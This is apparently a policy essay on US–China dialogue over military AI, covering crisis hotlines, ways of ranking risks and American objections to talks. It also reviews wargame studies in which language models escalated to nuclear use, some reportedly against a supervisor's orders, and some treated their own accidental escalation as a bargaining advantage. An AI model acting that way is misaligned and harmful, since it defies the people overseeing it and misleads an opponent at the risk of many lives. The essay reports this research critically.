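Sun's most ambitious idea concerns missiles, bombers and satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. He suggests that better verification, combined data from different kinds of sensors and shared situational awareness could help leaders judge whether an activated system has a nuclear purpose. The two rivals would have to share some sensor data during a confrontation, which would show each what the other's sensors miss. Neither military seems likely to agree to this until the simpler measures have worked for years.

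### Deciding which risks come first

Neither government could notify the other of every fault, so they would have to decide which faults matter most. In the joint paper of November 2025, Sisson compares three ways of ranking them.

The most familiar method multiplies the probability of a crisis by the seriousness of its effects. In an invented example, a drone fault has a one in ten chance of happening each year and would kill 100 people, so its expected toll is 10 deaths a year. A fault in missile-warning software has a one in a million chance each year and would kill 100 million people, so its expected toll is 100 deaths a year and it ranks first. But nobody could say whether its true chance was one in a million or one in 100 million, and at the lower figure its expected toll is one death a year and the drone fault ranks first.

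Sisson points out that there is no widely accepted way to estimate these probabilities, and this is true even for broad categories of crisis. Sun adds that there is too little data on real failures of military AI. Even if a system completes 300 missions without a serious failure, its owner can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one mission in 100 will go wrong. A software update makes that record less relevant. The probability of a crisis also depends on how the other government reacts, which no test of the equipment can measure.

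Another method is to count scenarios. For each category, such as reconnaissance, command or cyber operations, experts would list the foreseeable ways a failure or a government's decision could cause a crisis. Categories with more scenarios would rank higher. Sisson points out that some scenarios are unforeseeable, so the count can only be approximate. The count also depends on how finely the experts divide their cases. A team that treats "a drone attacks the wrong ship" as one scenario will rank drones lower than a team that lists ferries, tankers and fishing boats separately.

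The last method ranks technologies by how soon they will be ready for military use. Governments would deal first with systems that are nearly in service and leave distant ones for later. Sun calls this perhaps the most practical of the three, but he worries that an "immature" technology could advance suddenly. Governments using this method would have to revise their forecasts constantly.

Under any of these methods, the two governments could give priority to preventing the gravest harm to civilians, choose another priority or combine several. Sisson sees no reason to expect one method to prevent more crises than another, but does not accept this as an excuse for delay.

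Sun prefers a hybrid in which the two sides start with technologies close to deployment and monitor newer ones that might become higher priorities. He would also sort risks by cause (a government's decision, an outsider's interference or a technical flaw) and rank them by urgency and potential harm. He admits that present ratings rest largely on experts' subjective judgement, and wants standard methods based on data, some of which could come from his error logs.

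The hybrid needs information about how close each side's systems are to entering service. Militaries guard this closely, so each side can only estimate the other's progress. Experts, perhaps in an unofficial group, could still rank types of system from public sources and leave each military to apply the list to its own plans. Kahl proposes that the two countries build a shared catalogue of failures and incidents, sorted by risk, number of scenarios and time. He also wants them to agree on definitions of deliberate, accidental and unauthorised acts. Jiang's hotline would need these so that officers at each end used the terms in the same way.

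### What became of earlier hotlines

Dong and Qi both look to the Washington–Moscow hotline. By Dong's account, the two governments first formally used it during the Six-Day War of 1967, and again during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. In 1967 President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying only to investigate an attack on a US ship, which Israel had made in error. An AI incident channel would serve a very similar purpose, letting one side explain an alarming movement before the other draws its own conclusion.

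Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, say that the two superpowers used the line dozens of times. Caspar Weinberger, then the US defence secretary, called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. Its part in keeping the peace is uncertain because we cannot know how the Cold War would have gone without it, but both governments evidently found it worth using.

China and the United States have had a presidential line since 1998. In February 2008, after years of American proposals, they agreed on a defence telephone link. They added video to it in 2015 and set up a cybercrime line in 2016. Freeman and McFarland describe how well these and other contacts worked when something went wrong.

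| Year | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | China's foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledges radio messages and then ignores them; nobody seems to use the defence link |
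| 2020 | Beijing fears that President Trump will create a crisis before the US election | General Mark Milley reassures his Chinese counterpart over the defence link |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Milley cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese high-altitude balloon | China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refuses Austin's call |

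This is a poor record, even considering that calls that prevent a crisis are less likely to become well known. China's defence ministry said it refused the February 2023 call because Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for dialogue. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that the difficulty of reaching the Chinese military was "really dangerous", according to Fortune (2023).

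Carla Freeman, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, and Alison McFarland, a doctoral student at Princeton, explain the silence partly by how China makes decisions. Officials below the top have little authority to act, and one who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of foreign influence. Nobody wants to speak until the leaders have consulted the relevant party and state bodies and settled on a response, which may take days.

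Chinese leaders also suspect that Americans want a hotline so that they can talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation, Fortune reported. On this view, rules and hotlines make American patrols near China safer and therefore more frequent. Chinese leaders would prefer Washington to deal with what they see as the root cause, the American refusal to accept China's political system and respect its "core interests".

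Some of the reasons are strategic. Freeman and McFarland find that some Chinese experts treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which quick reassurance would weaken. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, as the weaker military power, cannot be as open as the United States. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua says Beijing puts building and concealing its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance.

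### Whether a narrower channel would do better

Qi's design addresses part of this criticism by leaving blame aside. Beijing could accept technical details about a stray American drone without conceding that the drone had any right to be there. Jiang's hotline is more open to the suspicion about excuses, since a government trying to escape the consequences of an incident would also call it "accidental" or "unauthorised".

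A short, fixed list could also help with the hierarchy. Freeman and McFarland favour risk expert Christian Ruhl's idea of a text line, which would let an officer acknowledge a message without formally replying. The first line between Washington and Moscow also carried text, which gave each side time to read carefully. If China's leaders approved Qi's list in peacetime, a duty officer could acknowledge an inquiry at once and report the time of an event, but would still need permission before giving an opinion on who caused it. Nothing in the record suggests that the leaders would easily grant this authority in advance.

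A slow reply does less harm if the other side expects it. In the earlier illustration, innocent governments supply checkable data in 90 cases out of 100 and attackers in 10, so if no data arrives, the probability of an attack rises from 50 per cent to 90. But if an innocent Chinese government could get approval to send the data within six hours in only 30 cases out of 100, six hours of silence would come from 70 innocent governments in 100 and 90 attackers in 100, and the probability of an attack would be only about 56 per cent. American officers who expected Beijing to reply as readily as Moscow once did would be far more frightened by the silence than the facts justified. Joint simulations could give them a more realistic figure.

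The narrow design doesn't address the strategic reasons for withholding information. A government that benefits from its rival's uncertainty will not want to clear it up, however short the form. Freeman and McFarland's comparison of 2020 with 2023 suggests when this matters. China welcomed reassurance in 2020, when it feared an American attack, but refused a call in 2023 about its own balloon. Beijing might therefore use an incident channel readily after an American system behaved strangely, when it needed to know what was coming. If a Chinese system malfunctioned, Beijing would have to supply the facts itself. The refused call is a discouraging precedent for that case, since the balloon was also an unmanned craft in the wrong place, and China said the wind had blown it off course.

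Where the governments put the channel could matter as much as what it carries. Jiang wants a dedicated military line, while Dong would build on existing arrangements. Godek and Elmgren, who work on a similar American design, would adapt the defence telephone link and the regular talks on safety at sea, adding agreed definitions, notification procedures and a review after each incident. China tends to suspend military contacts when relations break down, so a military channel could be cut off just when an accident was most dangerous. Freeman and McFarland recommend contacts that neither side is likely to cancel, including unofficial ones. They partly credit the success in 2020 to unofficial intermediaries who had passed Beijing's worries on to the Pentagon.

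A hotline could not have caught the kind of intelligence error that occurred in the spring of 2026. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Feng (2026) relays a CNN story about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An American analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo, and then used AI to write the intelligence report. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a closer review revealed the mistake.

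No system had visibly malfunctioned, so Beijing had no anomaly to ask about. The Americans could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but that would have warned a suspected smuggler that they were coming. A check inside the American military caught the error. If the troops had boarded, Washington would have had to explain very quickly that its intelligence was wrong, and Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that a chatbot had caused the error. A record showing which program had produced the claim, and when, would have been much better evidence than an apology.

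## American doubts about the talks, and the replies

Hotlines, notices and shared logs all require the American government to reach an agreement with Beijing, and many people in Washington think it shouldn't. Some oppose any agreement with China on AI. Others would accept talks as long as nobody signs anything, or would sign only after the United States had built a much bigger lead.

### Whether arms control suits AI

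James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis has taken part in negotiations with China. At a Brookings event in October 2026, he said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought they could more realistically discuss standards, principles and guidelines.

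R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published shortly before the presidents' May 2026 summit, cites two treaties to warn of the risks of signing limits on something as hard to verify as AI. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleship tonnage, and the other members had spent years designing their fleets around the limits by the time Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built freely. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then built a huge weapons programme without the knowledge of the countries that complied.

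Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They consider AI impossible to inspect and would rather the United States deny China chips and chipmaking tools than negotiate. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument, and that they edited it.

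They also cite the strategist Colin Gray, who thought that adversaries with very different strategic cultures could not agree on meaningful limits. The Cold War record is more mixed. McGuire notes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow signed a partial ban on nuclear tests and the hotline agreement. McGuire is himself unenthusiastic about talks. He worked on US–Russia arms control under the first Trump administration and led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden.

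The best reply is that most of the Tsinghua–Brookings proposals are confidence-building measures, so a country loses little if its rival cheats. If two navies agree to cut their drone fleets from 1,000 to 500 and one secretly keeps all 1,000, the honest navy is outnumbered two to one. If they agree on a hotline and one side never answers, the honest navy has lost only the cost of the line. The R Street Institute accepts this point, praises the Cold War hotline and would welcome crisis channels for AI.

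The reply doesn't cover Colin Kahl's pledge not to use AI against nuclear command networks, or the "AI-free zones" that the group discussed in 2020. A country that kept such promises alone would give up a real military advantage. McGuire thinks the two governments would probably be willing to restrict military AI only in decisions to use nuclear weapons. If he is right, they are unlikely to adopt Kahl's pledge, even though it also concerns nuclear weapons.

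### Talking without bargaining

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, want an official dialogue that involves no negotiation. Experts would share ways to test models and make them safer, and neither side would trade concessions. They suggest starting with models that help hackers, models that help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models, and limits on open-source models. They think even shared norms are too ambitious for now.

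The Tsinghua scholars' model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. In their view, each government had its own reasons for the policy, and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce it. But getting Xi's agreement took a year of difficult diplomacy, according to CNAS (2026). Beijing may have been happy with the policy and still worried about what else the statement might commit it to.

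Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and the talks would help both do it better. Sheehan thinks this doesn't require trust. Americans can't simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk "very seriously", but after a long technical discussion they can usually tell whether the Chinese side has thought hard about it. He would share a technique that made models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary, but he would walk out of talks if Chinese officials only wanted looser chip controls.

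Xiao Qian partly agrees. In her November 2025 reply to Sisson, she suggested starting with an academic and technical discussion, such as how to rank risks. Qi Haotian's view that military AI should be a core issue is a stronger challenge to the technical approach. In the crisis between A and B, civilian experts from both countries could have met monthly for years without B's navy learning whether A's defence program could act abroad on its own. Sheehan's method would help if the experts discussed military software, but either side would find that much harder to discuss.

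An article in The Diplomat (2024) argued for leaving security out of the talks so that negotiators could be more candid. It also said that military AI systems were rare, a reason that no longer holds now that both armed forces use AI widely.

The two camps disagree less about handling incidents than about the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider a promise by the two governments to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens. At the October event, Sheehan hoped the governments would find a way to communicate about AI incidents that cross borders, and Kyle Chan of Brookings thought this was feasible. Such a channel would be close to the one Qi proposes if military officers as well as civilian officials could use it. Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

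### What the Chinese military hides

In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, his February 2024 testimony to a congressional commission, Jacob Stokes of CNAS explains that Chinese planners divide military modernisation into three stages: acquiring modern equipment, linking it through networks, and adding AI and other new technologies. They call the last stage "intelligentization". In 2020 Beijing decided to speed up all three together by 2027.

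The People's Liberation Army (PLA) plans to use AI to find and attack weak links between American forces, such as satellite connections and supply systems, instead of fighting ship against ship. Finding these links during a battle requires processing more information than people can handle. FDD (2025), a submission from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also describes this doctrine, in which AI coordinates precision strikes on an opponent's command infrastructure.

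This doctrine makes Kahl's and Melanie Sisson's proposals on nuclear command harder to accept, because the PLA wants to use AI to help attack command networks, some of which also carry nuclear orders. Stokes warns that such attacks could add to the "use it or lose it" pressure on both sides.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far the PLA has got with military AI. Stokes found little public information about specific AI systems in service, and China's policy on lethal autonomous weapons is ambiguous. Researchers at CSET studied 343 Chinese military equipment contracts and found seven areas of AI investment, including drones, logistics and target recognition. Contracts show what an army is buying, but not how well the systems work or what commanders allow them to do. Stokes fears that a secret breakthrough could take the United States by surprise.

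He also lists reasons why the PLA might fall short, including a lack of skilled staff, corruption and rivalry between services. The Communist Party's insistence on political control could hold the PLA back or help it. Commanders may distrust a system whose decisions they can't explain, or leaders may prefer a machine they can program to an officer who might disobey.

Contact with Chinese companies, which develop much of the technology, is also getting harder. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese companies refused to meet a delegation of congressional advisers in July. At the time, Washington was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models.

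If the PLA reveals so little, talking to professors may seem pointless. Even if Xiao and Qi accepted every American proposal, no Chinese commander would have to change anything. Ryan Hass says he has heard doubts about unofficial dialogues in government and since leaving it. In his reply on the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman concedes much of the point, saying that an unofficial group can never claim better access than officials have and can only hope to contribute better ideas. Chan told the October audience that official talks are important because Chinese participants need approval from the top.

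The unofficial talks can prepare proposals, but only the governments can adopt them. Researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences attended the Tsinghua centre's seminar in July, so some of these ideas reach the military, though nobody has shown that commanders act on them.

Stokes draws a different conclusion from China's secrecy. He told the commission to collect more intelligence on the PLA and to hold talks with modest expectations. He suggested that the talks start with a ranking of military AI risks, selected information about testing, and the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), which his testimony partly adapts, likewise advises Washington to restrain China's military AI while negotiating confidence-building measures.

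This still doesn't explain why the PLA would reveal anything. Hu Bo argues that a weaker military may gain from keeping a stronger one guessing, and China's record of not answering hotline calls suggests that even a modest agreement could fail when needed. An American who expects no answer can still defend setting up the channel because it takes little effort, but should not count on it in a crisis.

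### Whether Beijing would use talks to catch up

McGuire thinks Beijing wants an AI dialogue mainly to get American technology. He says Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls at the only earlier official meeting, in Geneva in 2024. Hass, however, blames that meeting's failure on poor preparation. McGuire adds that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

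Dodge and Hochberg expect that China would sign limits on AI, ignore them at home and count on American law to enforce them in the United States. They also think that China, because it is behind, gains whenever everyone else slows down.

In May 2026 McGuire estimated that the United States led China in AI by eight months. A six-month pause in development by both countries would leave that lead unchanged, but a pause by the United States alone would cut it to two months. Beijing could therefore gain six months by secretly breaking a joint pause, whereas a hotline or a notice about a drone exercise would not affect the lead. The worry about unequal compliance is strongest against limits on developing AI, which the Tsinghua–Brookings group has not proposed. It has some force against rules on human approval, because American lawyers might enforce them strictly while Chinese commanders did not.

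America's lead may also be shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models scored about 3 per cent below their American rivals on benchmarks, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, China Daily reported. A country that has nearly caught up has less to gain from slowing the leader. But models with similar scores can still have important differences in ability. McGuire also expects Chinese companies to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American ones this year.

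Others worry more about theft than delay. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Views crossed party lines, as another Democrat, Andy Kim, was open to talks and James Lankford, a Republican, supported them. Tarun Chhabra testified to the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that the Chinese Communist Party seeks dominance, not coexistence. He helped lead the American team in Geneva and now heads national security at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies and supports strict chip controls.

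The evidence of technology theft is substantial. David Feith (2026), a former White House official, told senators in *AI and the American Dream* that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China advanced computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total. He also accused Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their answers and training on them. But all of this happened without an official dialogue, and someone who can buy smuggled chips or question an American model millions of times has little need for hints from officials at talks.

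Talks could still leak useful information. Sheehan admits that testing for a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it. He would discuss only broad approaches to testing when the details are too risky to share. Kahl similarly proposes exchanging testing principles but not code.

Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls at the embassy in Beijing, argues the opposite. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her saying that Washington can learn from talks where China is going with AI, and what is succeeding or failing. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This is a good answer to Americans who fear that only China would learn from the talks, but it would alarm a Chinese official, who could take it as proof that the Americans come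 to look for weaknesses.

Beijing may also have reasons to prevent accidents. Robles and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, quote James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, saying that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggests another motive. China had little influence over the early United Nations or Cold War nuclear agreements, but it is now powerful enough to help shape the rules for AI. A government that wants recognition as a rule-maker has some reason to keep its promises, at least where others can check.

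These motives can coexist, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the others. American negotiators can still protect themselves by keeping chips off the agenda and choosing what Kahl calls "no-regrets" measures.

### Why Chinese strategists doubt American offers

Xiao makes a similar complaint about Washington in her reply to Sisson. Besides the export controls that Beijing sees as containment, she cites technology alliances that exclude China and the American government's AI Action Plan, with its language about "winning the AI race" against China. She writes that, to Beijing, Washington seems to be denying China its right to technological progress. A Chinese official might well suspect that an American offer to cooperate on safety is another way of holding China back, much as Dodge and Hochberg suspect Beijing.

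American politicians have given her plenty of evidence. Pottinger (2026) titled his testimony *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* after the subject of a House hearing. At another House hearing, in June 2025, a committee member said, "We are in a new Cold War" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Edelman calls the arms-race description unhelpful.

Other American politicians, a group of Democrats, called for AI diplomacy with China in September 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

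McGuire wants to tighten chip controls until the American lead in AI grows to 18 or 24 months and China sees American AI as a profound risk to its security. He expects that Beijing, with little leverage, would then accept limits and keep to them. But that fear could also push China towards launching its nuclear weapons on warning of an attack. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments, whereas McGuire's plan would mostly frighten China.

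Xiao leaves out much of the American case, including smuggling and espionage. Dodge and Hochberg cite a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool against about 30 targets. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. Washington would have reason to restrict China's access to such technology even if no American official spoke of a race.

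Xiao accepts that some competition may be unavoidable and asks both countries to make it more transparent and predictable. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep safety talks separate from export controls. Beijing has accepted this to some extent, since it agreed to a new AI dialogue in September 2026 while American chip controls remained in place. Its delegates may still raise the controls during the talks.

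### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk the United States should accept to stay ahead. Much of it depends on facts that people could check, at least in part:

- Will Chinese officials keep coming, and discuss testing and accidents seriously, if Washington refuses to discuss chips? McGuire expects little good faith, and Sheehan is willing to find out. A few meetings would tell them more than another year of argument.
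- Does pressure make Beijing more willing to accept limits, as McGuire thinks, or does it destroy the confidence that an agreement needs, as Xiao thinks? The agreement in September fits both views, because Beijing may have agreed because of the chip controls or in spite of them.
- How far behind is China, and how much of the gap comes from chip controls? The smaller the gap, the less Beijing gains from slowing the United States and the less leverage McGuire's plan can offer.
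- Do ideas from the unofficial talks reach Chinese commanders? If PLA officers joined the official dialogue, or a duty officer answered an incident call, Americans would have better evidence than a scholar's assurance.
- Does AI make a crisis between the two countries more likely to get out of control? If it adds little danger, even cheap talks would achieve little. If it adds a lot, Washington has reason to talk even to a government that it expects to cheat.

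## Does AI make crises harder to control? The evidence

According to Keating's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), the brief 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan was probably the first in which two nuclear-armed rivals both used AI-augmented weapons. False reports, some of them AI-generated, flooded social media on both sides, making it hard to tell what was happening on the battlefield and pushing each government towards a more aggressive stance. The fighting stopped within days, and neither side used a nuclear weapon.

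One short conflict can't show whether AI made things worse. Most of the evidence comes from simulated crises, experiments, old false alarms and wars against much weaker opponents, and it is more relevant to some of the Tsinghua strategists' fears than to others. They fear that a rival will mistake an AI accident for an attack, that machines will leave leaders too little time to decide, that better reconnaissance will make a country doubt its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and that faulty advice from software will reach leaders as fact.

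### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, including Jacquelyn Schneider, had five language models run eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis. All five escalated early on, in patterns the researchers could not predict, and in rare cases they chose nuclear strikes. Those models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 test of 12 newer ones gave similar results, and that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

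The most widely reported simulation came from King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

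In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it used them or escalated further.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | Full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

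Full-scale nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, and a random accident built into the game escalated it to full-scale war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side made a nuclear move, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

This is partly due to the game's rules. Whichever side acted more forcefully in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession mostly hurt the side that made it. In a real crisis, both governments can prefer a draw.

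League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer some evidence that such rules matter. The researchers, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't tell whether the objective or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

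If the objective matters most, the danger depends on what armed forces ask their software to do. An AI adviser told to protect a fleet and avoid war may give very different advice from one told to win an island. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the Rivera experiment with a small model that had little safety training, running each version ten times. Asking the model to think about ways to reduce risk before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions disappeared. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48 per cent. A commander who wanted victory could write the opposite instruction.

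*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test and had milder results. It gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, varied which country was making the decision, and asked each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

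Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they counted. Payne counted games, which averaged about 16 turns, or some 31 choices by the two sides together. If every choice had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would contain at least one, which is still only half of Payne's figure. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap either. The way researchers set up the crisis probably accounts for much of the rest.

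The models' inconsistency may be the most worrying result for an officer who consults one. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could ask the same program the same question and take conflicting advice to their commander, each believing that it came from careful analysis.

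A model's country of origin made little difference to how often it chose nuclear options. Of all the models, the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek chose them most often, and the Chinese model ERNIE least often. The country being advised mattered more. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. In a smaller review, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. These results are somewhat reassuring for Beijing, but Jensen and colleagues asked every question in English, and the same model may answer differently in Chinese. They also had no human answers to compare with the models'.

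In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) say that games between language models provide data about the models, not about the people who would run a nuclear crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly says such games give limited insight into real escalation. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate readily because they learn from books and official statements full of threats, while governments keep their doubts private. Schneider also suspects the training texts. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she told Politico, according to The Decoder, referring to an American general notorious for his enthusiasm for nuclear weapons.

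Payne accepts much of this, and told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but worries that armed forces already use such models to advise human strategists. For the US–China case, these studies show that the advice can be aggressive and inconsistent and can depend heavily on how the question is worded, but they don't show that anyone would follow it.

### Accidents and deadlines in Payne's games

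Two features of Payne's simulation come closer to the danger that Xiao Qian and the other Tsinghua authors describe. When a model took a nuclear-level step, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that step with a more forceful one. Only the side that suffered the accident knew about it, and its opponent saw an apparently deliberate act.

At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games, but that figure is not evidence about real weapons. With a 10 per cent chance of an accident each time, twenty nuclear-level steps would produce at least one in about 88 per cent of games. The models' reactions are more interesting evidence, because some treated their own accident as an advantage. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure its gains.

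Xiao worries that a government with an honest explanation won't be believed. The models' responses instead identified some benefit in not explaining. Some Chinese experts also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage, and a leader who shares that view would be less inclined to use an incident channel, with or without an AI adviser. Still, the games had no such channel and penalized any side that looked weak.

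Payne also found that GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. On a scale where nuclear signalling began at 125 and full-scale war was 1,000, the median of the highest steps it reached in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It won none of its four open-ended games against other models and six of its eight games with a deadline.

The deadline meant that the side that was behind would lose when the last turn came, but it did not give the model less time to think. The result is therefore closer to the "use it or lose it" dilemma than to Qi Haotian's warning that speed leads to hasty decisions. It supports the idea that the fear of imminent defeat can make an otherwise cautious player dangerous, but it does not test the effect of having five minutes instead of thirty. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may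 not be the only cause of the difference.

### What people did in similar crises

Schneider's Hoover Institution games use human players, which she considers a defining feature of a wargame. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which Schneider co-wrote, describes a game in which 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams, advised an American president. In the scenario, small Chinese militia vessels surround an American carrier group near Taiwan, and the teams first recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfires and kills members of the Chinese militia.

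The researchers told groups that the weapon was either very accurate or less so, and varied how well its crew had been trained. Neither accuracy nor training made a statistically detectable difference to the players' recommendations. After the accident, the players responded differently depending on whether China seemed to want to escalate or to preserve the status quo. This fits Xiao's argument that the response to an accident depends on what each side thinks the other intends. But the players belonged to the country that had caused the accident, so the game did not show how the injured side would interpret it, the step Xiao considers most dangerous.

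Human experts escalated too. After the accident, 94 per cent of the groups that had already chosen aggressive steps did so again, and 65 per cent of those that had begun with de-escalation switched to aggressive steps. Language models simulating the same groups turned to aggressive steps in 73 to 86 per cent of the cases that began with de-escalation, so they were somewhat more aggressive than the experts but not fundamentally different.

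The researchers compared three models, and each imitated the experts only roughly. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. Describing the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no detectable difference. All three models are obsolete, so the exact scores matter less than the warning that a more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in for a human leader. None of the 2026 studies with newer models repeats this comparison with experts.

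In autumn 2025 Keating joined a later Hoover game in which American congressional staff and China specialists played the leaders of China's armed forces. During a standoff over Taiwan, they had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of all their ships. It had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Every group required a person to approve each shot, and kept that rule however dangerous the crisis became. The game's script still had the system malfunction and kill American service members. By the end the two countries were close to war.

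Since the script caused the accident, the game isn't evidence that human approval fails. It is slight evidence against the fear that commanders under pressure will hand their authority to machines. But an admiral who has just lost two ships may feel differently from a congressional aide playing a game in a Washington conference room, where no lives are at risk.

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a larger series of games to study the fear of losing nuclear weapons. The 580 players faced a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams learned that their nuclear command networks might be open to hackers, and some had a way to hack the other side's. Teams that feared for their networks felt no immediate pressure to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that were overconfident in their ability to hack the enemy and became more willing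 to attack its nuclear forces. Fear of hacking also led some players to automate launches or give subordinates advance permission to launch.

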